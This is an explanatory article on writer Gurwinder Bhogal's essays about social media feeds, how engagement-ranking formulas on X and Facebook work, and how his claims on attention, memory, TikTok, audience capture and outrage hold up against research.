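# Gurwinder Bhogal on the attention economy, algorithmic feeds and human thinking

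## Who Bhogal is and how an engagement-ranked feed works

Gurwinder Bhogal is a British writer on technology and psychology. Much of his work is about how social media affects its users. He believes that feeds built to hold attention weaken memory and concentration, reward extreme behaviour and make groups worse at thinking together. He publishes mainly in his newsletter, The Prism, and in the British online magazine UnHerd.

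Bhogal worked in web development, on projects that included Microsoft's search engine Bing, before leaving to write freelance, according to the podcast Forbidden Conversations. He then wrote for Quillette, Areo, The Humanist and the Sunday Express. He also wrote for the blog of Quilliam, a British think-tank that campaigned against extremism. Rabbit Hole Magazine, where he was a staff writer, lists that blog among his outlets, so his connection to Quilliam seems to have been as a contributor.

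Many readers first came across him on Twitter through his "megathreads", long chains of posts in which each post explained one mental model in a few lines. OSV, a newsletter that profiled him before an interview, dates three of them to February 2020, February 2022 and March 2023, with 40 concepts in each. He borrowed some of the concepts, such as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Another, "idiocy saturation", holds that people who don't think before they post can post more often than people who do, so the average post is stupider than the average user. In his essays, he similarly takes a named effect from psychology, applies it to the internet and extends it quite far.

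UnHerd has published his work since June 2023, often at about the same time as a piece on the same subject in his newsletter, The Prism, where he writes as Gurwinder. The two versions rarely share a title. The table lists his main essays on feeds and attention, with dates from the newsletter's archive and his UnHerd author page.

| The Prism | Date | UnHerd counterpart | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Intellectual Obesity Crisis | 17 May 2022 | none | |
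| TikTok is a Time Bomb | 21 January 2023 | TikTok: weapon of mass distraction | 23 January 2025 |
| Why You Are An NPC | 27 August 2023 | none | |
| Why Everything is Becoming a Game | 20 April 2024 | How games are used to control you | 13 April 2024 |
| How Social Media Shortens Your Life | 3 August 2025 | Social media is engineering amnesia | 1 August 2025 |
| 26 Useful Concepts for 2026 | 28 December 2025 | How to navigate the Year of Slop | 1 January 2026 |

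The two August 2025 texts open in nearly the same words, and The Free Press, an American outlet, ran a third version on 7 August. The other pairs match in subject and, except for the TikTok pieces, in date. Another related Prism essay, *The Perils of Audience Capture*, discusses how an audience affects the person performing for it.

### The attention economy

The attention economy is the business of capturing people's time and attention and selling it, mostly to advertisers. Social media users usually pay nothing, but the more time they spend on a platform, the more advertisements the company can show them. In *How Social Media Shortens Your Life*, Bhogal quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, on the question behind the early applications: "How do we consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible?"

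That is a business goal, and software can't act on it directly because nobody can work out how showing one post to one person this morning will affect next year's revenue. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains the usual workaround in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Platforms optimise for engagement, meaning the responses they can measure from moment to moment, such as likes, replies, shares and seconds watched. Engagement stands in for that goal because an engaged user is more likely to come back and see more advertisements, and platforms get a new measurement from every post they show.

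Platforms choose different stand-ins. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which led to many misleading thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time. Facebook uses a weighted mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. TikTok appears to combine likes and comments with play time, and treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal. Instagram shows a video to more people once it has held viewers' attention, according to Index on Censorship's *How TikTok and Instagram hook Gen Z* (2026), and creators there have about three seconds before a viewer scrolls on.

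### From behaviour to ranking

A recommendation algorithm is software that predicts what a user will respond to and uses that prediction to choose what to show. A feed whose posts are chosen this way, rather than by which accounts the user follows, is usually called a For You feed. X, formerly Twitter, is the best example because it publishes its code. The company released the code for its present For You system on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and has updated it since.

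When someone opens the app, the system first fetches a record of their recent behaviour, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. Narayanan calculates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos for 20 seconds on average and skipping half of them, generates behavioural records for more than half a million videos. Age, sex and location help when an account is new, but they soon matter much less than behaviour.

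Next, the system gathers candidate posts. Examining every post would take far too long, so a fast, rough search cuts the pool to a few hundred. According to X's documentation (X, 2026), its candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and anything the user has already seen.

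For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways. Narayanan summarizes the logic as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts. X's model outputs a separate probability for each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, pausing on the post (which engineers call "dwell") and following the author. The 15 also include four negative actions: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

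The system then collapses those probabilities into a single number:

**score(user, post) = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)**

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. Each w is a weight, which the company sets according to how much it values the action. Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights. Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula when it released an earlier version of its code in March 2023, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

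The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company pick the weights and change them often. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported on a Russian security-news site that copying a link to a post then counted for 40 times as much as a like. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's running commentary on the code, puts the weight of "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by December, against 0.708 for a like. If that reading is right, a predicted "not interested" now cancels about 79 equally likely likes. Because the weight multiplies a predicted probability, a post can lose score when the model predicts that people will dislike it, even if nobody has yet.

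The feed then sorts posts from highest score to lowest, after some adjustments. X, for instance, lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one account can't fill the screen, and a final filter removes spam and gore.

Whatever the user does while scrolling becomes data for the next round of ranking. If they reply to a certain kind of post, the model will tend to predict more replies to similar posts, and more of them will reach the top. Narayanan points out that platforms have come to rely on implicit feedback, such as how long someone watched, because it is far more plentiful than deliberate ratings. People also have the least control over this kind of feedback. Someone may linger on an angry video and regret it afterwards, but the system records only the lingering. In 2023 Narayanan credited Twitter for leaving dwell time out of its published formula, since optimising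 for it promotes posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. X's list of predictions now includes dwell time.

A feed's predictions of engagement are poor for any one person and post, but across millions of people they are good enough to find what will spread. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over five in a hundred.

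Bhogal writes of "attention engineers" who design both interfaces and algorithms to warp users' sense of time. Narayanan agrees that companies employ behavioural experts and use their knowledge to design the apps, but says that very little of it goes into the ranking, which finds patterns in the records without determining why they hold.

### A worked example

Suppose a city council cuts the opening hours of three libraries from six days a week to four. Two people post about it. One gives the new hours and links to the budget paper. The other writes that the council is shutting the city's libraries and that everyone who voted for it should be ashamed. The second post is wrong, since no library is closing. The feed has to rank the two posts for a reader who follows local news. The numbers are invented.

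| Predicted response | Weight | Probability, calm post | Probability, angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Share | 10 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The calm post scores 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.17, and the angry post scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.37. The angry post's score is more than twice as high, although the reader is less likely to like it and three times as likely to want to get rid of it.

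The angry post leads because of replies. Without them, the calm post would lead by 0.12 to 0.07. Whoever set the weight of a reply at 10 may have had a good reason, perhaps that replies are a sign of conversation, which is the purpose of a social network. The formula has no term for anger, and it has none for accuracy, so the calm post gets no credit for being right. If the reader replies to the angry post to point out that no library is closing, the correction counts like any other reply. If that raises the predicted chance of a reply to the next such post from 0.030 to 0.036, that post's score rises to 0.43.

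The result depends on the weights. With these probabilities, the two posts tie when a reply is worth 2, and the calm one comes first when it is worth less. A penalty for "not interested" heavier than −70 would also put the calm post first. So an engagement formula doesn't necessarily favour anger, but it does when angry posts draw more of the responses that the company has chosen to value highly.

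Something like this happened at Facebook, which in 2018 adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions". It was a weighted sum of the same type, with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Narayanan reconstructs what followed from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Facebook had given a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, presumably to identify posts that were about to spread and promote them. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage and division were gaining reach, contrary to the company's aim. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents mostly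 end too early to show it.

In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to spot posts that users in surveys had judged "bad for the world", so that it could push them down the feed. The first version worked, but it also led people to open the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker one. Nobody at the company had set out to promote objectionable posts, but it knowingly left more of them high in the feed than the first version had, to keep people opening the app.

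Bhogal builds his argument on this loop. Feeds adapt to whatever holds people's attention. People who can scroll without having to choose or remember anything do less of both, and they fill up on gratifying but useless information, a condition he calls intellectual obesity. Creators and ordinary users also adapt to what gets rewarded, and some are reshaped by their followers, which is called audience capture. He argues that people eventually become worse at reasoning together.

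## How feeds and information overload are said to weaken attention and memory

Bhogal's claim about what feeds do to an individual mind changes across three essays. In *The Intellectual Obesity Crisis* (2022), he argues that people consume more information than they can use. In *TikTok is a Time Bomb* (2023), he makes the much bigger claim that short videos cause mental faculties to waste away. In *How Social Media Shortens Your Life* (2025), he mostly drops that claim and argues mainly that hours of scrolling leave almost no memories.

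### Information as sugar

Bhogal thinks curiosity has become a liability, as the craving for sugar did. People evolved to crave sugar because it was a scarce source of energy for most of human history, but industry then made it cheap. Bad information satisfies curiosity about as well as good information does and is easier to make, so people competing for attention mass-produce what he calls "junk info".

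Bhogal considers information junk if nobody can use it, whether or not it is true. Dostoevsky's novels are fiction but teach readers a great deal about people, while most verified facts change nothing for the person who learns them. His example of junk is a photograph of a home-cooked burger posted without the recipe. This test seems too strict. A photograph of a friend's dinner may be worth seeing as news of the friend, even if it doesn't help anyone cook, and keeping up with friends is a large part of why people use social media.

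Bhogal thinks a steady diet of junk information leads to "intellectual obesity", in which half-remembered scraps fill the mind until people can no longer tell what is relevant. In his account, they worry about trivia and get angry about falsehoods, which sends them back for more, and meanwhile they aren't learning or thinking about anything else. The point about lost time is hard to dispute, since people could spend an hour of scrolling on reading instead. His claim that junk information also damages judgement needs evidence.

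Bhogal insists that the sugar comparison is more than rhetoric. He cites a 2019 brain-imaging study by Kenji Kobayashi and Ming Hsu at Berkeley, *Common neural code for reward and information value*, and takes it to show that the brain's dopamine system responds to information as it does to food. Hsu encouraged this reading by comparing idle curiosity to a liking for empty calories, in the report excerpted in Slashdot's *How Information is Like Snacks, Money, and Drugs To Your Brain*. But according to M3 India, the experiment compared information with money. The overlapping brain activity is decent evidence that people value information for its own sake, but not that they lose control of their appetite for it or that indulging it harms them.

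### Short videos and disused faculties

In his TikTok essay, Bhogal argues that because the clips are so short, an hour on TikTok gives the recommendation algorithm far more data than an hour on YouTube. He adds that watching them takes very little effort, since viewers don't need to search for anything, follow anyone or keep a plot in mind. He believes that memory and concentration need exercise, so he expects people who watch these clips for hours a day to lose both.

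Bhogal acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet studied long-term TikTok addiction and that he was extrapolating from research on internet addiction in general. He reasons that if passivity wears down mental faculties, TikTok should wear them down most because it is the most passive platform, but he never establishes that passivity has this effect. Television is even more passive, since viewers don't have to swipe, and Bhogal accepts the implication by blaming television as well. The harm also depends on what scrolling replaces, since someone who would otherwise have watched television loses little mental exercise by watching TikTok.

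As signs that decline has already begun, he offers brain scans, falling IQ scores and a survey of children's career hopes.

Bhogal says brain scans show grey matter shrinking in people addicted to smartphones. Scans taken at a single point in time can show that heavy users have less grey matter in some region than light users, but not that it shrank. People with such brains may simply find phones harder to put down. There is very little evidence of this kind on short video. Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the endless scroll*, reviewed 42 studies of short video and people aged 25 or under, and only one used MRI. Its researchers scanned 111 Chinese college students and found an association between short-video addiction scores and grey matter in the cerebellum and the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in weighing rewards. Ebster and colleagues describe the difference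 as enlargement, the opposite of what Bhogal reports for smartphones.

Bhogal wrote in 2023 that the average Western IQ had fallen steadily since 1970. Norway has some of the best data on this because its army tested nearly every young man. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), analysed the scores of about 730,000 men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. Men born in 1975 took the test in the early 1990s, so Norwegian scores were still rising throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Bhogal may have mistaken a year of birth for the year scores began to fall.

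Bratsberg and Rogeberg then compared brothers. If scores had fallen because less intelligent parents were having more children, or because of immigration, the decline should have disappeared among men with the same parents. Instead, among brothers born after the peak, the younger ones tended to score lower, by enough to account for the whole national decline. So the cause is probably something in the environment that changes over time within a family. It could be schooling, reading habits or media, and technology remains a possible cause, as Bhogal suggests. But smartphones can't have started the decline, because most of these men had taken the test before the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, and TikTok came a decade after that. Television, which Bhogal also suspects, fits the Norwegian data badly too, because the Norwegians born in the 1960s were the first to grow up with it and their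 scores were rising.

The careers survey is the weakest of the three. Bhogal reports that Chinese children most wanted to be astronauts and American children influencers. He appears to mean Harris's 2019 poll for Lego, run around the fiftieth anniversary of the Moon landing, in which 3,000 children in the US, Britain and China picked from a short list of jobs. American children most often picked "vlogger/YouTuber". Wanting to be a YouTuber is not a loss of ability, and nothing in the poll connects that wish to TikTok.

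Bhogal seems to have noticed some of these problems. When he revised the essay for UnHerd, he softened several of the sentences, but not all of them (Bhogal, 2025).

| Subject | The Prism, January 2023 | UnHerd, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Western IQ since 1970 | "has been steadily falling" | "seems to have steadily fallen" |
| Technology's part in that | "common sense suggests it's at least partly" to blame | "could in part be due to" it |
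| Mental faculties | "fall into disuse and disrepair" | "are liable to" do so |
| TikTok as a geopolitical weapon | "could prove" devastating | "is" devastating |

He also cut Reddit users' anecdotes about "TikTok brain", a passage on "digital dementia" (a loose term for anxiety, depression and failing memory in heavy internet users), and his admission that long-term studies were missing. He left the brain-scan claim unchanged and kept a closing reference to "neurological ruin", which is hard to reconcile with the new caution elsewhere. He became more confident in the weapon claim, although he had added no evidence for it.

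### China and Western demand

Bhogal also asks whether the Chinese Communist Party means to use TikTok as a weapon against the West while protecting China's own children from it. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs a separate app called Douyin for users in China. Tristan Harris, an American technology ethics campaigner whom Bhogal cites, called Douyin the "spinach" version of TikTok because it shows children science experiments and educational videos. Children can use Douyin for only 40 minutes a day, and not at all between 10pm and 6am.

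To explain why the party might think this way, he turns to Wang Huning, its leading ideologist and a member of its seven-man Standing Committee. Wang spent six months travelling in the United States from August 1988 and published *America Against America* in 1991. In Bhogal's summary, Wang believed that American markets turn everything into a product, including the traditions that hold the country together. He also believed that technology keeps advancing with no purpose beyond more technology, and that Americans fill the resulting emptiness with drugs, fast food and amusements. Wang expected the system to collapse eventually, and he wanted China to avoid this by having the state instil "core values".

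Bhogal sees that doctrine in China's treatment of ByteDance. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, had wanted popularity alone to decide what Douyin showed, and at first the app was full of teenagers singing and dancing. In April 2018 the state media regulator ordered ByteDance products out of Chinese app stores. Zhang apologised for content out of line with "socialist core values", and the company advertised for thousands more moderators, preferably Communist Party members. Yet the party lets ByteDance offer the same kind of entertainment abroad. Bhogal suggests that it may be content to watch the West ruin itself, or may be speeding the process up, an idea he takes from the British philosopher Nick Land.

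Bhogal concedes that there is no hard evidence of Chinese intent but argues that intent doesn't matter: "If TikTok is not a murder weapon, then it's a suicide weapon." In his view, Western consumers want effortless pleasure and Western companies compete to supply it, so at most TikTok is speeding up something that was already happening.

This conclusion is sensible, because the contrast between Douyin and TikTok is weaker than Bhogal makes it sound. Douyin's 40-minute limit covers registered users under 14, so it doesn't affect most teenagers. Short video had more than a billion users in China by 2023, according to *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction*. Ebster and colleagues reviewed 42 studies linking heavy use to poor attention and memory, and 31 of them came from China. If China had kept a healthier version for itself, its students should be unlikely to show these symptoms.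 A simpler explanation for the double standard is that the Chinese government regulates childhood in China but not in other countries.

Since Bhogal blames demand, he doesn't expect much from a ban. He says it might stop the theft of data, but another short-video site would take over the theft of attention, and YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and X's For You feed already existed. He also rejects Wang's cure, because he thinks autocrats are as short-sighted as anyone else. Parents can set controls on their children's devices, he says, though he admits that children get round these easily. In the long run he wants public awareness to make such apps unfashionable, as happened with cigarettes. Cigarettes are an imperfect precedent, though, because governments also taxed them, restricted their advertising and barred smoking from workplaces.

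In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or lose access to the market. President Trump repeatedly delayed its enforcement, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American operation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Americans still have a For You feed, so the change of owner hasn't addressed the problem Bhogal cares about.

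### Time and memory

In his 2025 essay, Bhogal asks why half an hour on a feed seems to vanish. He says that how long something feels in the moment depends on how aware people are, while how long it feels afterwards depends on how much they remember. A holiday passes quickly but feels long afterwards because it leaves so many memories, while a wait at an airport drags but feels short afterwards. He argues that scrolling feels short both at the time and afterwards, because people are barely aware of time while they do it and remember little of it later.

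Bhogal argues that desensitisation makes people forget what they see in feeds, even though feeds select for exciting and alarming posts and people tend to remember exciting events. When every post is alarming, alarm becomes routine, and people don't remember what is routine. He adds that people remember things best as stories, but consecutive posts are unrelated, and he compares scrolling to reading a book in a windstorm.

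The rest of the essay compares social media design to casino design. Bill Friedman, a gambling addict who became a casino manager in the 1970s, advised owners to build winding paths with as few right-angle turns as possible, because a sharp corner makes people decide where to go next, and they may decide to leave. Early social media feeds had an end, which prompted the same kind of decision, but infinite scroll and autoplay removed it. Notifications serve the same purpose as the cheering that Friedman wanted gamblers to hear from the next cubicle, and by splitting attention all day they make time slip away even when the app is closed.

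Some of this has good support. Bhogal cites experiments in which TikTok and Instagram users underestimated how long they had been on the app after only a few minutes, even when told to keep track. In *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Amanda Baughan and colleagues gave 43 Twitter users a modified version of the app. People described slipping into normative dissociation, a state in which they took nothing in, which Bhogal had already mentioned in the intellectual obesity essay. This happened less when the researchers added features such as custom lists, labels marking what users had already read and time-limit reminders. The study is close to a direct test of the right-angle turn, though a small one. Some participants also said the absorption was a pleasant break. Al Majalla's *Brainrot* reports that a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube intentionally built addictive platforms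 that harmed a young woman's mental health.

None of this shows that memory itself gets worse. Bhogal asks readers to recall what they saw the last time they scrolled. Most will struggle, but they would probably struggle to recall last Tuesday's newspaper too. Forgetting things that never mattered is part of healthy memory. To show that scrolling impairs memory, researchers would have to find that heavy scrollers are worse at remembering other things, such as a lecture or where they left their keys.

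In the newsletter version, Bhogal also makes a stranger claim, that screens may speed up the body as well as the mind. He suggests that disrupted sleep could bring on earlier puberty, and cites a study of 7,212 adults in which people with more screen time had aged faster on various biological measures. He acknowledges that other unhealthy habits might explain part of this. He left both points out of the UnHerd version, and the argument about memory doesn't depend on them.

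He recommends putting the corners back by picking up the phone only for a stated purpose and choosing experiences that would make a good story. For some weeks, whenever he caught himself browsing YouTube aimlessly, he allowed himself to watch only videos by people with terminal cancer, and the algorithm began recommending more of them.

### Distraction and lasting damage

Bhogal tends not to distinguish between two possible effects of phones. A phone might distract people while they use it or while it buzzes on the desk, and it might leave them less able to concentrate after they've put it away.

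The claim that phones distract people is easier to support. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, a 2025 paper on phones and attention, cites an experiment in which 2.8-second interruptions broke people's concentration and increased their errors on a task whose steps had to be done in order. Reading a notification can easily take that long. Some researchers have replicated the original finding that a silent phone does harm just by being in the room, while others have found no effect.

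Most of the evidence for lasting damage is correlational. In *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pooled 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found that people who used short video more had poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (−0.41). These correlations are substantial for psychology, but short video use still accounts for only about 14% of the variation in attention.

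In one study that Ebster and colleagues reviewed, 3,036 Chinese secondary-school students repeated strings of digits forwards and backwards, a standard test of working memory. Those with more symptoms of problematic TikTok use managed shorter strings, but their anxiety and depression accounted for part of the gap. In another, 14 Austrian students who reported watching more than four hours of short video a day showed a weaker brain response to rare images than 15 lighter users did. That is consistent with poorer attention, but the sample was tiny. Ebster and colleagues graded the certainty of 12 of the 42 studies as low and the other 30 as very low. Nearly nine in ten studies collected data at only one point in time, and all those that measured use relied on people's own reports rather than phone records.

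In studies that measure people only once, poor attention could easily be a cause of short-video use rather than a result. One team modelled data from 563 Chinese students on the assumption that inattention leads to boredom and boredom leads to short video, and the data fitted. People who have trouble concentrating will find a feed of 20-second clips more appealing than a novel. Very likely the influence runs both ways, but these studies don't show how strong each effect is.

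An experiment can give better evidence. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls, texts and the internet on computers still worked. The researchers randomly assigned half to start at once and half to wait two weeks as a comparison group. They measured attention with a task in which pictures fade into one another and people must press a key for most of them but not for a rare few.

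Castelo and colleagues estimated that attention improved by about as much as it declines over ten years of aging, or about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and people with ADHD. Ninety-one percent of participants improved on at least one measure of attention, mental health or well-being.

The trial's main weakness is that few people completed it. Only 57% installed the blocking app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks, according to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*. Ferdinand notes that people who kept the block on for at least ten days already had better attention and mental health before the trial began, so they may not be typical. Everyone also knew that the study was about smartphones, and some may have tried harder on the second test because they expected to do better. However, Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile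 devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that people who complied only partly still improved, though by less.

The result both supports and weakens Bhogal's argument. It is the best evidence available that constant mobile internet reduces people's concentration, and the effect looks large. But whatever these adults had lost, they regained a good part of it within two weeks, which is not what we would expect from atrophy or "neurological ruin". The trial also can't isolate the effect of feeds, since the app blocked maps, email and news along with TikTok. Blocking so much may even be why it worked. Bhogal himself cites a study of 35,000 people in which those who quit social media felt only slightly better, and often spent the time they'd saved on other apps.

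Bhogal worries most about children, and the question is harder to answer for them. A chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that adolescence is a sensitive period, when watching hours of very short videos every day is especially likely to change how the brain develops. If so, teenagers might not recover as quickly as adults. Nobody has yet run the study needed to settle this, which would have to follow children for years, measure their usage with data from their phones, and test their attention after a long break from the feed.

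## How rewards from an audience are said to produce outrage and tribalism

Bhogal thinks feeds also change the people who post on them. Likes, replies and new followers arrive within minutes of a post, and he believes these rewards shape how people behave and eventually who they think they are. He first made this argument about professional creators in *The Perils of Audience Capture* (June 2022), and later extended it to ordinary users, political tribes and protesters.

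### Audience capture

Bhogal starts from the "looking-glass self", the American sociologist Charles Cooley's term for how people work out who they are partly by imagining how others see them. He thinks this served people well when the others were family and neighbours. Couples who care about each other's opinion, for instance, tend to grow towards each other's ideals, which psychologists call the Michelangelo phenomenon.

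Online creators see themselves through the reactions of strangers, whom they know only through comments and numbers. Outlandish behaviour gets the most attention, so creators do more of it. The exaggeration becomes a brand that new followers expect, and creators have to keep it up. Eventually both creator and audience mistake the caricature for the real person, and anything milder seems fake.

Bhogal stresses that this goes beyond a business decision to give people what they want, describing it as a "gradual and unwitting replacement of a person's identity". He claims both that rewards change what creators do, which few people would dispute, and that they change who creators believe they are, which is a much bolder claim. To support the bolder claim, he cites some effects from psychology, such as the tendency to take on the presumed traits of one's avatar in a virtual world (the Proteus effect)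 and to behave differently near pictures of eyes. These effects are small and mostly temporary, so they give little support to the idea that rewards can replace a person's identity.

### Nicholas Perry

Bhogal therefore relies mostly on his main example, Nicholas Perry, an American YouTuber better known as Nikocado Avocado. In Bhogal's telling, Perry was a mild-mannered vegan who posted videos of himself playing the violin, and hardly anyone watched. After giving up veganism, he switched to mukbang, a South Korean genre in which people eat on camera while chatting to their viewers. Those videos found an audience, and commenters dared him to eat more and more, until he was eating a fast-food restaurant's whole menu in one sitting. He ended up with over six million subscribers across six channels, serious health complaints and a loud, abrasive manner. Bhogal concluded that the persona had taken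 over Perry's own personality. He thought Perry probably couldn't escape it, because after so many years in character he would feel like an impostor if he stopped.

In September 2024 Perry posted a video in which he took off a panda mask and revealed that he had lost 250 pounds. He had spent two years posting old recordings to hide this, according to Deccan Herald's *Why a YouTuber's drastic weight loss went viral* (2024). He filmed one Burger King review in 2022 and held it for a year. He also shaved his head to avoid being recognised in the street, and a few other YouTubers kept his secret. He told The New York Times that he "was in total control the entire time".

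This weakens the bolder claim. Perry says he started the project in 2022, the year Bhogal declared him lost. For two years the character kept gorging in public while Perry lost weight in private, which would be difficult for someone who could no longer tell the two apart. In 2021 he had already told Mel magazine that his videos were "all completely scripted" and that he exaggerated the character for clicks. He had also abandoned an earlier audience when he denounced vegans as hostile and unstable.

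But Perry is a performer who had just fooled millions of people, which gave him good reason to say that he planned it all, and Know Your Meme notes that some viewers thought he was putting a new spin on his past. He may well have planned the last two years but not the earlier weight gain. Even if he was exaggerating for clicks, that is what the modest claim predicts. The audience rewarded excess and he supplied it, even in the video revealing his recovery, where he loudly ate a giant tray of noodles. He also really did gain the weight, whether or not he was acting.

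Bhogal also applies the theory to the political commentators Louise Mensch, a former Conservative politician, and Maajid Nawaz, who founded Quilliam. In his reading, each posted something speculative that went viral, attracted followers who wanted more, and then offered them wilder theories. He infers this from their public output and has no direct evidence of their motives. Someone who sincerely changes their mind will also gain followers who agree and lose those who don't, so a sincere change and one driven by an audience look much alike from the outside.

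His defence is to choose the audience that will shape him. He tried to attract open-minded followers by posting open-minded things, and he thinks his megathreads helped because they covered too many subjects to please anyone with a single cause. He also keeps his public image vague. He reasons that if his followers expect him to think independently, this should push him towards being the person he wants to be.

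This advice is sensible and follows from the theory. But if audience capture is largely unconscious, Bhogal is badly placed to judge whether he has avoided it, as he partly admits. His audience came for long lists of named mental models, so it may also reward him for finding a named effect behind everything.

### From creators to everyone else

Most people have almost no audience, but they still see how many likes their posts get. In *Why Everything is Becoming a Game* (April 2024), Bhogal explains the appeal of likes using experiments by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained pigeons to peck a button for food. The pigeons pecked most when the food came immediately and unpredictably. They also learned to value the click of the dispenser and kept pecking for it after the food had run out. Bhogal thinks likes affect people in the same way as the click affected the pigeons. People want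 respect, a like feels like a small piece of it, and nobody knows in advance whether a post will be ignored or go viral.

Bhogal argues that gamification, the use of points and rewards to steer behaviour, has turned politics on X into a contest in which players score by attacking the other tribe. He says everyone ends up angrier and nobody wins, but neither side will stop while the other continues. He compares this to a thought experiment by Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose violence he condemns. In it, rival kingdoms share a forest, and each must clear as much land as it can to feed a larger army, or its neighbours will conquer it. Eventually the forest is gone and all the kingdoms collapse.

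The comparison makes the game sound harder to leave than it is. A user who stops arguing on X mostly gains free time, whereas a kingdom that stops clearing trees gets invaded. Bhogal seems to agree, since he ends the essay by pointing out that Skinner's pigeons kept pecking because they were caged with nothing else to do.

Bhogal argues in *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (February 2023) that clever people often don't see through all this, because intelligence helps people reach whatever goal they have, and truth is only one possible goal. If someone mainly wants to belong, intelligence helps them defend what their group believes. He relies on experiments by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. Participants who were good with numbers read a table of results more accurately than others when it was about a skin-rash treatment, but the most numerate showed the most political bias when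 the same figures were about gun control.

Kahan's results don't involve feeds. Bhogal mainly blames elite universities for teaching students to win arguments. One of his examples is Samuel Cartwright, a nineteenth-century American physician who invented a mental illness to explain why slaves ran away. At most, social media gives people a bigger audience when they defend their side.

*Why You Are An NPC* (August 2023) is about people who skip the reasoning altogether. An NPC, or non-player character, is a figure in a video game that follows a script. Bhogal thinks people behave like one when they borrow opinions to save effort, and he describes five ways of doing it:

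- Conformists accept the mainstream view.
- Contrarians accept its opposite.
- Disciples copy an idol.
- Tribalists copy their political side.
- Averagers take the midpoint of any dispute.

He admits that everyone does this on some subjects, because nobody has time to study them all. He suggests having no opinion on most things and researching a few properly. For issues in between, he recommends finding the best advocates on each side and believing whoever is most convincing. This advice is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay, in which he warned that the people who argue best are often skilled at defending nonsense.

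Bhogal opens the NPC essay by saying that algorithms are getting better at shaping behaviour, but he hardly mentions them again. One finding he uses, that most people take their opinions from a few "opinion leaders" who follow the mass media, comes from American sociologists who studied newspapers and radio in the 1940s and 1950s.

The last of these essays, *The Rise of Neotoddlerism* (August 2024), is about protest. "Neotoddlerism" is Bhogal's word for the belief that activists can get what they want by making a scene. He contrasts two protests from June 2024. More than 60,000 people marched through London for wildlife and got little coverage, while a handful of Just Stop Oil activists sprayed orange paint on Stonehenge and made the front page of every major British newspaper. Activists learn from this that stunts get them noticed. But Bhogal points out that stunts tend to put the public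 off, even when it agrees with the cause.

The striking contrast is in newspaper coverage, which protesters knew how to attract long before feeds existed. In 1914, for example, the suffragette Mary Richardson slashed a Velázquez in the National Gallery with a meat cleaver. As with TikTok, Bhogal mostly blames demand, and he wants readers to stop clicking.

### Rewarded outrage

These tendencies are older than social media, so the argument depends on whether feeds make them worse. Testing it means finding out whether rewards from other users make people angrier, and whether the recommendation algorithm adds to that anger.

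The best-known evidence on rewards is *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues. They trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, a less political group, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines flight.

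When likes and shares on a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers controlled for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The result also held when they accounted for news events, which could have increased both outrage and likes. Users responded to feedback that exceeded their average for the past week, much as reinforcement theory predicts. Two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with a combined 240 participants, gave similar results.

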